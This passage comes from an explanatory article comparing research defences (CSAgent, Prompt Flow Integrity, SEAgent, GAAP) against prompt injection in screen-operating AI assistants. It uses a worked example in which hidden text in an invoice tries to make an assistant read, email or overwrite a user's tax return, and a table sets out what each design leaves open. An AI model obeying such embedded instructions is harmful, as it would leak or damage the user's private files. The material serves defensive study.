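Most of these designs need clear tool calls. A "send email" call has a name, a recipient and a body, so a rule can check each one. An assistant that operates the screen may output only a tap at a certain position, which gives a rule less to check. Its input is also harder to separate by source, because one screenshot can contain both Alice's own notes and a stranger's message.

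CSAgent tries to identify which function an agent's tap would run, so that it can apply the rules for that function. Before an app's release, a language model searches its source code for the functions that run when someone presses a button, and other software traces what those functions do. When the agent later tries to tap the screen, CSAgent finds the button at that position and looks up the rules for its function. In tests on Android apps, CSAgent found nearly twice as many screen elements as one existing tool and about four times as many as another.

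The method needs an app's source code, so an assistant's maker can't easily apply it to another company's banking or messaging app. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this obstacle and hope that app developers will generate the policies themselves. They also consider web pages harder, because sites vary more and a larger share of the attacks involves misleading content.

### Use in shipped assistants

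Prompt Flow Integrity, ACE, SEAgent, GAAP and CSAgent are research systems, and their papers name no shipped assistant that uses them. Some products have related features, such as Siri AI's risk evaluation and the spotlighting that Apple offers developers, but neither tracks a stranger's text through a task so that a rule can be enforced when that text reaches an action.

### Running the invoice test

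In this example, the operating system lets the assistant read and change all of Alice's documents and send email. The labels and policies are correct, and she has given no earlier approvals. The table shows what the hidden text can achieve.

| | Prompt Flow Integrity | SEAgent | GAAP | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What else can it make the assistant read?** | Nothing | The tax return | The tax return, but the model's provider receives it only if Alice agrees | Whatever the policies allow for her request |
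| **What can it change?** | Nothing | Only things rated low in sensitivity | Anything the assistant's tools can change | Whatever the policies allow for her request |
| **What can it send?** | Nothing | Nothing through tools rated moderate or high | Only what Alice approves for that recipient | Nothing by email, since she asked for none |
| **Who decides?** | Alice, when the invoice's text enters an answer or an action | The policies | Alice, for each item and recipient | The app's policies, then Alice if they don't match |

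When Alice picks the invoice and asks for the total, all four designs can prevent the theft, though GAAP can do so only if she refuses one request. None can guarantee a correct total, and only GAAP leaves the original return exposed to damage.

If Alice asks for help with her paperwork without naming a file, the designs become much less convenient. CaMeL and ACE have to plan before anyone knows what the folder contains. Prompt Flow Integrity can have the restricted part sort the documents, but it has to ask her before any of them determines the next step. SEAgent would let the assistant read everything, but once it had opened the invoice, it could not file a form or send a reply. CSAgent may find no purpose that matches such a vague request. GAAP works better because it asks which files may go to the model's provider and then lets the work continue, but the hidden text could still make the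 assistant overwrite the return.
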